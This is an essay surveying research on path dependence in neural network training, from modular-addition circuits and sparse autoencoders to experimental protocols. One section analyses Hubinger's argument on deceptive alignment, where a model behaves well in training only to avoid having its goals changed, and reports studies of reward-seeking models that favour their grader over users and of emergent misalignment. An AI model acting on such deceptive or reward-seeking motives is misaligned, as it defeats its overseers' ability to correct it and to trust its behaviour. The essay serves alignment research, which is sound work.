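A direct test for hysteresis changes a setting partway through training and checks whether the run joins the path of runs that used the final setting throughout. *Unsupervised neural-implicit laser absorption tomography for quantitative imaging of unsteady flames* (2025) reports no hysteresis in such a test. Its networks reconstruct a flame from laser measurements, and a setting called γ controls the strength of the regularisation penalty. Some networks started with γ at 10⁻¹⁰ and others at 10⁻⁶, and both groups switched to 10⁻⁸ halfway through training. There were ten networks per condition, and all those that switched quickly joined the path of the networks that had used 10⁻⁸ from the start and headed for the same endpoint.

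In this experiment the penalty stayed on until the end and helped determine the answer, as in the one-weight example above. The result therefore fits a problem whose final settings allow little variation in the answer. It does not show that the networks matched internally, or that other kinds of network would also lose the effect of an earlier penalty.

The experiment with direct preference optimisation described at the start gave the opposite result. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B with five seeds for each of the two paths to β = 0.01. The scores compare the model's probabilities for right and wrong answers, and are positive when the right answer has the higher probability.

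| Type of question | 200 steps at 0.01 | 200 steps at 0.02, then 200 at 0.01 | Paired p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Output format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resistance to false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

The model did worse on average after the longer path on all three types, and Pollanen interprets this as lasting damage from the higher β. The direction was the same for all five seeds. For logic, a rank test that uses only the order of the differences gives p = 0.0625, the lowest value possible with five pairs. The evidence for a difference is therefore moderate, and neither of the two lower p-values in the table would remain significant after the usual correction for three comparisons. The logic score also averages only three questions, and the model's scores on them can differ widely. In one run at β = 0.01, it scored +2.38, −0.62 and −1.62.

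The more serious problem is that the second path is longer, and further preference training can damage abilities that it does not reward. Pollanen presents the extra steps as making the result more striking, since one might expect more training to help. A separate single-seed sweep supports the explanation that the extra steps did damage. After 200 steps, the logic score was +0.04 at β = 0.01 and −0.02 at 0.02, so the higher setting alone made a difference of only 0.06, compared with 0.41 between the two paths. One seed is too few to settle the matter, but a control with 400 steps at 0.01 would.

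The experiment used AdamW, whose running averages of past gradients could also have caused the difference. If the second stage kept these averages from the first and the decay factor was the usual 0.999, about 45% of the average of squared gradients at the last step still came from the first stage. In that case, the difference might have faded with more steps at the final setting.

### Chosen nudges and ordinary variation

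In the comments under *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, one commenter wanted to bet that most current network designs have basically no path dependence, because training results replicate so well. Another accepted and pointed to an online demonstration in which a two-layer network, 500 neurons wide, learns to separate two classes of points. The second commenter trained it in three ways: without a penalty, with an L1 penalty (on the sum of the weights' absolute values) throughout, and with the L1 penalty for only about the first 100 steps.

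The network with the temporary penalty learned a different boundary between the classes from the network that never had a penalty, and this boundary persisted for at least 5,000 further steps. The theory of diagonal networks suggests that this happens because the penalty shrinks the weights. Removing it then resembles restarting from a smaller scale, and small starting weights favour solutions that use few features.

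The commenter who gave the example counted this lasting difference as path dependence, while the other used the term only for variation seen across ordinary runs. If almost no random start leads to a particular end state, repeating the run with new seeds would almost never reveal it, even if a simple penalty early in training could produce it.

The narrower usage suits a developer who wants to know whether a recipe will give the same result again, or whether tests on one model apply to another from the same recipe. Repeated runs alone can answer these questions, but the answer depends on which differences between runs count as ordinary. Different seeds clearly do, while small differences between two laboratories' versions of a recipe may or may not.

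The broader usage suits a developer who wants to change the outcome, or who fears that a temporary mistake will have lasting effects. For these purposes, it matters little how rarely random initialisations lead to the other end state. But this usage needs a limit on the size of the intervention. Without one, an experimenter could start training at almost any solution that fits the data, so every network with several such solutions would count as path dependent.

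The experiments with starting scale show that a single recipe can have little path dependence in the narrower sense and a great deal in the broader sense. With low-rate SGD at a batch size of 128, ordinary reruns at one scale usually differed in accuracy by less than a point, while deliberately changing the scale before the first step moved accuracy by up to 26.5 points. With the well-tuned recipe at the same batch size, both differences nearly vanished. As another commenter under the post argued, path dependence probably varies between training processes, and developers can treat it as something to choose.

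## Comparing the internal workings of separately trained networks

Two networks can give the same answers through different computations, and the difference may affect their answers only on unfamiliar inputs, as it did for the BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI. A similarity score such as CKA can show that two networks differ internally, but not what either one computes. Researchers try to identify the algorithms trained networks use by studying their parts.

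### Clocks and pizzas

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Many of the networks placed the numbers around a circle and then used one of two methods to add them.

The clock algorithm adds the two angles and reads the answer from the resulting angle. The pizza algorithm averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. On a 12-hour face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock, and the midpoint of 6 and 10 lies towards 8 o'clock. Both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and both midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8. Every answer has its own line through the centre, so the network only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint.

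Each algorithm gives every possible answer c a score, and the network picks the highest:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between consecutive numbers. It is a whole multiple of 360°/59, and that multiple is called the frequency. The extra factor in the pizza score is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre, where all the lines meet. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle can be next to each other on another.

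Zhong and colleagues used these formulas to tell the algorithms apart. They compared a network that uses ordinary attention (the part of a transformer that computes how much each token draws on the others) with one whose attention weights are fixed to be equal.

| Test | Fixed attention (pizza) | Learned attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the scores' slopes with respect to the two inputs (1 = identical) | 0.99 | 0.33 |
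| Spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same a − b, relative to its spread over all pairs | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

When the researchers left the fixed-attention network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for certain values of a − b. The learned-attention network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. Modular addition has only 59 × 59 possible inputs, and both intact networks answered all the test pairs correctly, so the two methods led to different errors only after the researchers damaged the networks.

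The network's architecture largely determined which algorithm it learned. Zhong and colleagues mixed learned and fixed attention in varying proportions. Networks with a high share of learned attention mostly learned the clock algorithm, and those with a low share mostly learned the pizza algorithm. Wider networks needed a higher share to learn the clock algorithm. This result is not path dependence in any of the three senses, because they all hold the architecture constant.

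There is less evidence about initialisation. With fully learned attention and a width of 1,024, the researchers obtained a pizza network "after several tries". Every training step used all the training pairs, so data order cannot explain why that try differed from the others. The starting weights could explain it, but the random choice of training pairs may also have varied.

Networks using the clock or pizza algorithm were also a minority. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for circular arrangements of the numbers. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms these networks used for later study.

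### One algorithm or two

Two later papers from an overlapping group of researchers argue that the clock and the pizza are more alike than they seem. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe both as versions of one abstract method. The method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one recover a whole number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If those remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10, because no other number below 91 is in both the 7s list (3, 10, 17 and so on) and the 13s list (10, 23, 36 and so on).

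In a network, each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and several frequencies together single out one number. According to a theorem by McCracken and colleagues, when there are 59 numbers, five random frequencies have at least a 90% probability of giving the right answer a score that exceeds every other by more than a tenth of the maximum. The researchers also tested this description by replacing every neuron in networks without attention with a fitted sum of waves, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

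Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, challenge the distinction between clocks and pizzas more directly. They examined all the neurons of one frequency together, in the first layer after attention, where clocks and pizzas should begin to differ. In clocks, the points for all input pairs filled a disc, as in a pizza, rather than lying on the expected circle. This was true even of a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Across hundreds of networks, those with learned attention differed only slightly from those with fixed attention, though the difference was statistically significant. In networks that received the two inputs side by side instead of added together, the points formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut).

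Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock does not occur naturally in practice. Their finding concerns the first layer, however, while the dependence on a − b that Zhong and colleagues measured concerns the output scores, so both results can be right. Whether two networks "use the same algorithm" depends on the level at which one describes them:

| Level of description | Networks with learned and with fixed attention |
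|---|---|
| Answers | The same |
| Score of the right answer | Depends much more on a − b with fixed attention |
| Shape of the first-layer representation | Nearly the same |
| Abstract algorithm | The same |
| Frequencies | Vary from run to run within each type |

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues use a broader description, under which even the torus is the same kind of solution as the disc, because flattening a torus in a certain way gives the disc. Described this way, the solution hardly depends on initialisation in the networks they studied, though the frequencies still do.

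### Delayed and steady learning

How a network learns a task can also vary. In grokking, it learns the general rule long after memorising the training data, whereas in steady learning it does both together. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) produced both with the same data, architecture and regularisation by multiplying the starting weights by a constant, with larger weights leading to grokking. The comparison therefore tests how learning depends on a hyperparameter, the scale of the starting weights.

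One task was addition modulo 113. The other was to classify a 16 × 16 grid of magnets, each pointing up or down, as ordered or disordered. Within each task, grokking and steady learning led to the same features. In modular addition, each neuron mostly responded to a single frequency. On a scale where one evenly weighted pair of sine and cosine scores 0.5, the networks averaged 0.43 after grokking and 0.53 after steady learning. In the magnet task, every neuron in the final layer tracked the grid's energy, which depends on how many neighbouring magnets point in opposite directions. That agreement is partly by design, since the researchers had included training grids that a network could classify correctly by energy but not by the overall balance of up and down.

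The encodings did not always match. To measure how compactly a network stores its solution, Manning-Coe and colleagues set the smallest weights to zero, a growing fraction at a time, and recorded the accuracy. If a is the average accuracy over all fractions from 0 to 1, then

compressibility = 1/(1 − a)

A network that scores 100% until half its weights are removed, and 0% after that, has a compressibility of 2. In modular addition, steadily trained networks became more compressible as their starting weights got smaller, while grokked networks all had about the same compressibility. The magnet task showed no clear relationship. *Same features, different encodings*, a conference abstract by Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton, presents the work as a study of path dependence. It adds handwritten digits as a third task and again reports matching features.

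The difference in encoding also depended on other settings, and it disappeared when the batch size rose from 64 to 200. In the most extreme case, the researchers could remove 95% of the weights with a 5% loss of accuracy. That network had ten times the usual weight decay, and its frequency score had dropped by almost a factor of ten. "Same features, different encodings" therefore fairly summarises the moderate cases, but where the encoding differed most, the features differed too.

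### Detours on the way to a solution

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, compared whole training runs instead of finished networks. For each task, they trained 40 copies of a network with different seeds and recorded 14 statistics of the weights over time, such as their average size and variance. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which treats a run as a series of moves between a few unobserved states, each with its own typical statistics, and used it to map the sequences of states that runs pass through.

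For addition modulo 113, the map forked as runs left the starting state:

| First move | Runs | Average epochs until the network generalised |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the final state | 2 | 1,810 |
| Through state 2 | 34 | 2,950 |
| Through state 5 | 4 | 5,450 |

Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs avoid it and runs that spend longer in it take longer to generalise. States 2 and 5 are both detours. The overall size of the weights fell moderately on the direct route, less on the way to state 2 and more on the way to state 5.

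The forks depended on the training recipe. When the researchers added a normalisation layer and reduced the batch size, the network learned about 30 times faster and all runs followed the same route. ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, also followed a single route until the researchers removed its normalisation layers and the shortcut connections between layers. A detour can therefore indicate an unstable training recipe, even if the task has a simpler path to the same result.

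This is evidence about how quickly the networks trained. All the modular addition runs reached low loss in the same final state, and Hu and colleagues did not test whether slow and fast runs ended with different algorithms. Networks that followed the same route through the map could still differ, because the map contains only summary statistics of the weights.

### Heads and neurons in language models

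Language models are too large for anyone to describe their whole algorithm, so researchers compare parts of them. The best-known part is the induction head, a type of attention head that continues repeated sequences. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head selects which earlier tokens to take information from. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in the text and "Harry" has just appeared again, an induction head raises the probability of "Potter".

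Induction heads appear at predictable points in training. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found them at around step 1,000 of 143,000 in all seven Pythia models it examined. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that batch size and the length of the training texts predict when they appear, and that three seeds gave nearly the same timing in each of six setups. The timing therefore depends strongly on hyperparameters and little on the seed. However, the time at which a head appears does not determine when the model can use it on a given text. Baherwani and colleagues found that the ability to copy a repeated sequence emerged at different steps for different sequences, even within one model.

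The layer where a head forms varies more between seeds than the time when it forms. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked heads that attend to the previous token. In the smallest Pythia model, these heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared all attention heads, whatever their function. They trained up to 50 copies of each of 26 small language models, and matched each head in one copy with the head in the same layer of another copy that had the most similar attention pattern. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity of the best matches fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Replacing Adam with AdamW made the heads of deeper models more alike across copies. A hyperparameter can therefore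 reduce the effect of the seed on a network's internal workings, and in this case it did so while hardly changing the models' performance.

The 0.70 is hard to interpret on its own. Attention patterns contain no negative numbers, so even unrelated heads score above zero, and picking the best of several candidates raises the score further. Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was more alike across copies than the heads were. But they measured the stream with CKA and the heads with a different score, so the two results are not directly comparable.

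Individual neurons match less often. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 trained with different seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons consistently respond to the same inputs across copies. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that such neurons appear early in training, that over 80% remain universal at later stages, and that removing them clearly raises the loss. The other neurons may still hold the same information across copies, since two models can spread it over different combinations of neurons.

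### Variation in the measuring tool

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to express a model's activations as sums of a few "features" from a long list. Many of these features are easier to interpret than individual neurons. But the autoencoder also starts from random weights, so training it twice on the same model can produce different features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured this variation by training autoencoders on one fixed model with the same data in the same order. Two autoencoders that differed only in their seed shared 42% of their features for Pythia-160M and 30% for the much larger Llama 3 8B. This shows that an autoencoder's features depend on its initialisation, but it does not show whether two language models would differ.

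Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the features that one autoencoder finds and another misses. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a feature with a similar direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. The unstable features contributed little to reconstructing the activations, and many responded to surface details such as fragments of words.

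As a group, however, the unstable features from one autoencoder covered much the same directions as those from another. Two autoencoders can divide up a shared region differently, just as positions on a map can be described by distances north and east or along two other directions. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data, but note that it may not explain every unstable feature. The percentages also depend on the threshold, since fewer features count as stable under a stricter one.

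A control experiment used autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any features were stable, yet an automatic method produced convincing explanations for some of the features. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a feature belongs to the model.

Comparing two language models through their autoencoder features requires knowing how well two autoencoders trained on the same model agree. If autoencoders for two separately trained copies of Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features by a comparable measure, they would agree as well as two autoencoders for a single copy.

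## Which sense the arguments about AI alignment need

AI safety researchers especially care about networks that behave alike but differ inside, because one model might have the goals its developers intended while another might have different goals and behave well in training only so that training does not change them. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) calls the second case deceptive alignment.

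Both models would behave the same way in training, so the data cannot determine which one a developer gets. That depends on the inductive biases of training, its tendencies to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Hubinger analyses the question twice, first assuming high path dependence and then low.

### Hubinger's two cases

Both analyses assume training so varied and difficult that a model can succeed only by understanding the world and what its developers want. Three kinds of model would meet this standard:

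- An internally aligned model has the developers' goal as its own.
- A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it.
- A deceptively aligned model has some unrelated long-term goal, and does what the developers want as a means to it.

If path dependence is high, one has to ask how each kind of model would form, how many changes that would take and how much each change would improve performance. Every route to these models begins with proxies, which are rough goals that work well enough early in training. For example, in a video game where the coin is always at the right-hand edge, an agent may learn to go right instead of looking for the coin.

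To produce an internally aligned model, training would have to perfect the proxies before the model learns how its own training works. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely because each further improvement to a proxy brings a smaller gain, so gradient descent should improve the proxies and the model's knowledge of the world at the same time. A very simple goal, such as predicting text, might be an exception.

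Once the model has learned how it is trained, it contains more information about what the developers want than its proxies capture. Gradient descent can then improve performance by making the model act on this information. One way is to replace the proxies with a pointer to the information, which produces corrigible alignment. But many pointers are only nearly right. For example, a duckling that follows the first thing it sees will follow the wrong thing if that is not its mother. Each such error lowers performance until training corrects it, so reaching corrigible alignment takes many corrections.

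The other way is to extend the proxies into long-term goals. An agent that wants to keep getting coins forever, and knows that training would alter it if it performed badly, has a reason to do exactly what the developers want for now. Hubinger argues that this small change brings the full gain in performance at once. After the change, the content of the goal no longer affects performance, so gradient descent puts no pressure on the goal to change.

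If path dependence is low, the route does not matter, and the question is which finished model the biases of training favour. Hubinger considers two biases: simplicity, meaning how little information it takes to specify the model's algorithm in the weights, and speed, meaning how little computation the algorithm needs. He treats a model as a picture of the world, a planning procedure and a goal. Internally, corrigibly and deceptively aligned models all need much the same picture and procedure, so the difference in simplicity comes from the goal. An internally aligned model has to store the whole training objective and a corrigibly aligned one has to store a correct pointer to it, but a deceptively aligned model can have whichever long-term goal is simplest.

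Favouring faster models counts against deceptive ones, because a deceptive model must also work out that playing along serves its goal. Hubinger expects this to help little. He cites as evidence language models for which the smallest version that fitted the training data also performed worst on new data, so a developer who favoured speed would get a model that performs worse.

He leans slightly towards low path dependence but concludes that deception is the default in both cases. He leaves open how strongly training favours it. A disadvantage of 10 bits would make the aligned model about 1,000 times less likely (2¹⁰), which modest measures might overcome, while 10,000 bits would require a fundamentally different way of training. He thinks more tests of behaviour would not be enough, because all three kinds of model pass them.

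One reader objected that a deceptive model also needs an internal pointer to the training objective, because it has to identify what to imitate. An aligned model could use the same pointer as its goal, so deception would lose its advantage in simplicity. The reader also doubted that extending a goal is a small change, because the model must first be able to plan over long periods. Both objections apply whether path dependence is high or low.

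Hubinger's evidence for high and low path dependence mixes the senses of the term. For high path dependence he cites the BERT models of McCoy and colleagues, which differed in their data order and the starting weights of one layer. For low path dependence he cites grokking on an arithmetic task, which always ended in the exact solution. A listener pointed out that grokking does not happen in this example without weight decay, and Hubinger agreed. His example of a result unaffected by early training therefore still depends on a hyperparameter.

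### The objection about order

Another commenter asked which assumption in the high-path-dependence analysis would, if taken to one extreme, turn it into the low-path-dependence analysis. Hubinger replied that it was presumably path dependence itself, but that he was not sure what the question meant. The commenter then said that the analysis seemed to assume that each step changes the model in the direction that lowers the loss on all the training data, and that training never moves the model between states with equal loss. Under these assumptions, the same data produce the same updates in any order. The final model could therefore depend on the data but not on their order, so the commenter doubted that the analysis described path dependence at all.

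The commenter is right about data order, since there is no order to vary if every step uses all the data. But under the same assumptions, the result can still depend on initialisation or hyperparameters. The one-weight model with two basins had a single training example and exact gradients, but still ended at 1 or −1 depending on its starting weight. Hubinger's argument concerns the order in which a model acquires knowledge and goals, not the order in which a developer presents the data.

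The exchange also shows that his high-path-dependence argument does not need training runs to differ. Suppose gradient descent nearly always finds the short route to deception. Every seed, shuffle and reasonable recipe would then produce a deceptive model, so a researcher would measure low sensitivity to all three. Predicting that result would still require following the steps of training. The argument relies on property H in Hebbar and Hubinger's list, the absence of a way to compare finished solutions directly. A large spread between seeds would if anything weaken the argument, because some runs would presumably have taken another route. The low-path-dependence argument does need starting weights and training order to make little difference, since either could otherwise keep training away from the simplest solution.

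### Six implications and the sensitivities they need

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* lists six ways in which path dependence matters for alignment and places them all on one scale from high to low, although they depend on different kinds of sensitivity.

| Implication | What has to be true | Sense needed |
|---|---|---|
| Checks during training are reliable | Traits found midway survive the rest of the run | High dependence on the order of stages |
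| Goals carry over to new situations | Traits survive as the model becomes more capable | The same, measured off-distribution |
| Early interventions work | A small early change has a lasting effect | High dependence on order or on past hyperparameters |
| Laboratories get consistent results | Small differences in recipe do not matter | Low dependence on hyperparameters |
| Developers can build a chosen prior | The route does not decide which solutions training finds | Low dependence on initialisation and order |
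| Misalignment is likely or unlikely | Differs between Hubinger's two cases | Low dependence on initialisation and order in one case, none of the three in the other |

A check halfway through training is useful only if the trait it finds lasts. Comparing finished models trained with different seeds cannot establish this. Putting models with different earlier training through the same final phase comes closer, and in Mutlu's digit classifiers the earlier differences survived that phase. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues, however, that a language model's character can drift during reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers or actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This stage can use as much computation as pretraining or more, on very different data, so the result of a check made before it may no longer hold afterwards.

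The same reasoning applies to goals. Hebbar and Hubinger imagine AI systems that learn to automate a factory and later become capable of building a robot army or hacking the internet for more computing power. Whether a goal learned on the simpler tasks persists depends on later training. Tests on factory work could not show whether it had persisted, because models with different goals might all do that work well.

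Early interventions need the outcome of training to be sensitive to something the developer can control. Inserting special examples early instead of late works only if the outcome depends on training order, and a temporary penalty works only if the outcome depends on past hyperparameters. Dependence on random starting weights does not help, because if changing the seed moves the outcome as far as the intervention does, the developer cannot count on the intervention in any single run. Hebbar and Hubinger warn that adversarial training in the middle of a run might only build "shallow patches", which later training erases.

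Seed studies are most likely to mislead when they are used to judge consistency across laboratories. Suppose a laboratory trains 50 models with different seeds and finds all of them honest. This is good evidence about a 51st model from the same recipe, but not about a model from another laboratory with a different batch size or learning-rate schedule, because all 50 runs used the same batch size and schedule. Such differences can go unnoticed, as a changed learning-rate schedule did at first when Tang and colleagues retrained a Pythia model. Hebbar and Hubinger note that a badly copied recipe might also damage a model's abilities, which would alert the developer. The developer would not get this warning if the change affected the model's goals but not its abilities.

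Laboratories differ in much more than their hyperparameters. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a test for reward-seeking, in which a model comes to pursue whatever produces its reward instead of the intended task. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run and taught each that its grader favoured one thing and its users or developers another. The later versions followed the grader more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. So a result from one laboratory's model need not hold for another's, but the models, data and training recipes all differed, and the comparison cannot show which difference was responsible.

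To build a chosen prior, a developer would set up training to favour, for example, short programs, small circuits or few sequential steps of computation. This could still work if different seeds gave different models, as long as the starting weights and the order of training did not put the favoured solutions out of reach. Hyperparameters, by contrast, are among the tools the developer would use to shape the prior. If training were insensitive to all hyperparameters, the developer could change its bias only through the network's design or the data.

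*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the Bayesian view to reinforcement learning. It proves that a generalised posterior over policies (rules for choosing actions) concentrates according to the local learning coefficient, a measure of a policy's complexity. The theory predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret, which earn much less reward than possible, to complex ones with low regret. A test in a small grid world showed this pattern, with regret falling sharply as the coefficient rose. This supports the idea that a static measure can help predict what training finds, but separate runs could all move from simple to complex policies and still end with different ones.

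### When a model produces its own training data

A commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* expected most of the path dependence that matters for safety to come instead from a model's behaviour affecting its own training data. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so a small early difference changes the data it learns from next. This doesn't happen in ordinary pretraining, where the text is the same whatever the model predicts.

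A simple calculation shows how strong this feedback can be. Suppose a model solves a type of problem with method A in 10% of its attempts, with method B in 1%, and fails in the other 89%. A and B always earn the same reward. Each option has a score s, and the model chooses it with a probability proportional to eˢ. In the basic policy-gradient method, the average change in a successful method's score is

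change in score = η × p × (1 − R)

where η is the learning rate, p is the method's current probability and R is the share of attempts that succeed. Because of the factor p, the score of A at first rises ten times as fast as that of B. By the time 99% of attempts succeed, the model uses A in 98.6% of them and B in 0.4%. The ratio has grown from 10 to 1 to about 250 to 1, although B is just as good.

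Bayesian updating would have left the ratio at 10 to 1, because a success is equally good evidence for both methods. This difference matters for predictions like those in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which combines the behaviour that training selects for with implicit priors over a model's patterns of thought, and compares this to updating a prior. In the example, the method that the prior favours does win, but the feedback turns a moderate preference into near certainty. If A and B start out equally likely, the average update keeps them equal, so the winner depends on chance. A few lucky early samples give one method a lead, which the average update then widens.

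The post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics of this kind and uses a toy model to study how the outcome of reinforcement learning depends on the starting checkpoint. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses how particular solutions come to dominate during training when a program checks the model's answers. It sorts solutions into strategies according to the model's initial parameters. Within a strategy, training makes a solution more likely if its "evolution advantage" is above a threshold, and otherwise shifts towards other solutions.

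In this setting, the function T(w, h, d) needs another input for the random numbers that select the model's attempts. Two runs with different starting weights train on different data even if they share these numbers and the order of the problems, because the attempts also depend on the weights. The measured effect of the starting weights therefore includes the effect of the resulting data. The objection about order is also limited here, because it assumes that the training data is fixed.

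When asked about this setting, Hubinger said that it basically changes nothing. Training can be defined as everything that happens before the model first has the chance to do catastrophic harm that feedback could not correct in time. That definition settles where training ends, but two runs could still reach that point after learning from different data.

Varied training can counteract an early lead, so feedback does not always make the result depend on the starting point. Suppose B is a general method that works on many types of problem, while each type has its own special method like A. Every success with B raises the same score, but each special method gains only from its own type. With equally common types and the same starting probabilities as before, B wins once there are more than ten types, though it would need ten times as many if it started out ten times rarer.

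*Physics of RL* reports the same kind of relationship for reward-seeking in another toy model. The less likely a model is to reason about reward at the start of training, the more varied the training has to be for that reasoning to dominate. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, offers a general framework for such effects, called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several training procedures and models. Knowing the pressure behind a trait would help a developer remove its cause and interpret differences between runs. A strong pressure in one direction should produce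 the same trait under most seeds, while the effect of a weak one depends more on the starting model and chance.

Formulas for the average update cannot show how much individual runs vary. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi make this point about training several agents together. Exploration, the environment and the gradient updates all add randomness, which the traditional equations average out to show the general trend.

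### Seeds in misalignment experiments

Some variation between reinforcement learning runs is easy to see. Hubinger cites repeated runs of one set-up in which some agents learned the task and others learned almost nothing. Variation in goals is harder to detect because the agents may all score well. Several experiments on misalignment do not measure this variation. The reward-seeking result for o3 comes from checkpoints of one run, which show how that run developed but not whether a second run would have developed the same way. Tice and colleagues likewise trained each version of their models only once.

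The same question arises for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The copies could fall into two separate groups, like the clusters that Zhao and colleagues found in other tasks, and an average rate of misaligned answers would not show this. If a fifth of the copies were misaligned, an experimenter who trained three would have a 51% chance of seeing no misalignment.

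Repeating the fine-tuning from one pretrained model would also leave out the variation from pretraining, which was usually larger than the variation from fine-tuning in Yang and Park's experiments. Ten fine-tuned copies of one model could therefore all show a misaligned trait to a similar degree, even if fine-tuned copies of a model from another run of the same pretraining would not show it.

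## Experiments that would tell the three senses apart

The experiments described so far used different networks, tasks and outcome measures, so comparing their results cannot show which kind of path dependence is largest in a given network. A small laboratory could find out with five experiments on one network, such as an image classifier that trains in minutes.

| Experiment | Question | Cost in full runs |
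|---|---|---|
| Repeat one run with everything fixed | How much do networks differ when the experimenter changes nothing? | 6 |
| Cross 4 initialisations, 4 data orders and 2 settings, with two runs of each combination | Do starting weights, order and settings matter on their own, or only in combination? | 64 |
| Change the setting only early in training | Does a past setting leave a lasting difference? | 8 |
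| Reverse two stages of data, then add a common final phase | Does the order of stages leave a lasting difference? | 16 |
| Branch runs at five points in training | When does a run stop being sensitive to small changes? | 38 |

The experiments take 132 runs in total. At 15 minutes per run on one graphics processor, that is 33 hours, including 16 for the 64-run experiment.

### The noise floor

Pham, Qian and colleagues showed in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (2020) that fixing every seed does not always make two runs identical. They trained an image classifier 16 times with the same starting weights, batch order and image alterations, on the same type of graphics processor. Test accuracy still ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%. One cause is rounding error, which varies because a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time.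 The software may also pick whichever version of an operation runs fastest at that moment. And when several processes load data in parallel, batches can arrive in a different order even though the experimenter is trying to hold that order fixed.

The laboratory should therefore begin in the strictest mode, with a single loading process and deterministic versions of all operations. Summers and Dinneen report a speed penalty of about 15% for making cuDNN deterministic. Three runs in this mode should be identical. *A PDE-based Explanation of Extreme Numerical Sensitivities and Edge of Stability* (2022) includes such a check, in which three runs had the same accuracy to two decimal places at all 11 points recorded over 200 epochs. Different weights can give equal accuracy, so comparing hashes of the weights is safer. A hash is a short code that almost certainly changes if any weight does.

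Three more runs in the ordinary, faster mode give a first estimate of the noise floor, which is how much networks differ when the experimenter has changed nothing. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* uses the term more loosely, for the differences that result from changing a seed that sets both an adapter's starting weights and the data order. That definition suits a comparison of recipes, but it includes two of the effects that this protocol has to separate.

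For Summers and Dinneen's classifiers, the noise floor was almost as large as the whole spread between runs, but it can also be very small. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained an image generator repeatedly and measured FID, a score for how closely a large set of generated images resembles real photographs.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of FID |
|---|---|
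| Nothing but hardware irregularities | 0.047 |
| Data order | 0.221 |
| Starting weights | 0.294 |
| Random noise that the training method adds at each step | 0.336 |
| All of these | 0.438 |

Hardware noise accounts for only about 1% of the full variance here. The variances for data order, starting weights and added noise sum to about 1.3 times the full variance, so the interactions between them are modest. The weights of generators with identical seeds still typically differed by 5–6% of their overall size. But FID describes 50,000 images at once and could miss differences between individual images, so a laboratory should measure the noise floor separately for every outcome it plans to compare.

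### Sixty-four runs

The main experiment consists of 64 training runs, two for each combination of four initialisations, four randomly shuffled data orders and two hyperparameter settings. The two settings could be the standard learning rate and one 10% higher, which is about how much two laboratories' versions of a training recipe might differ.

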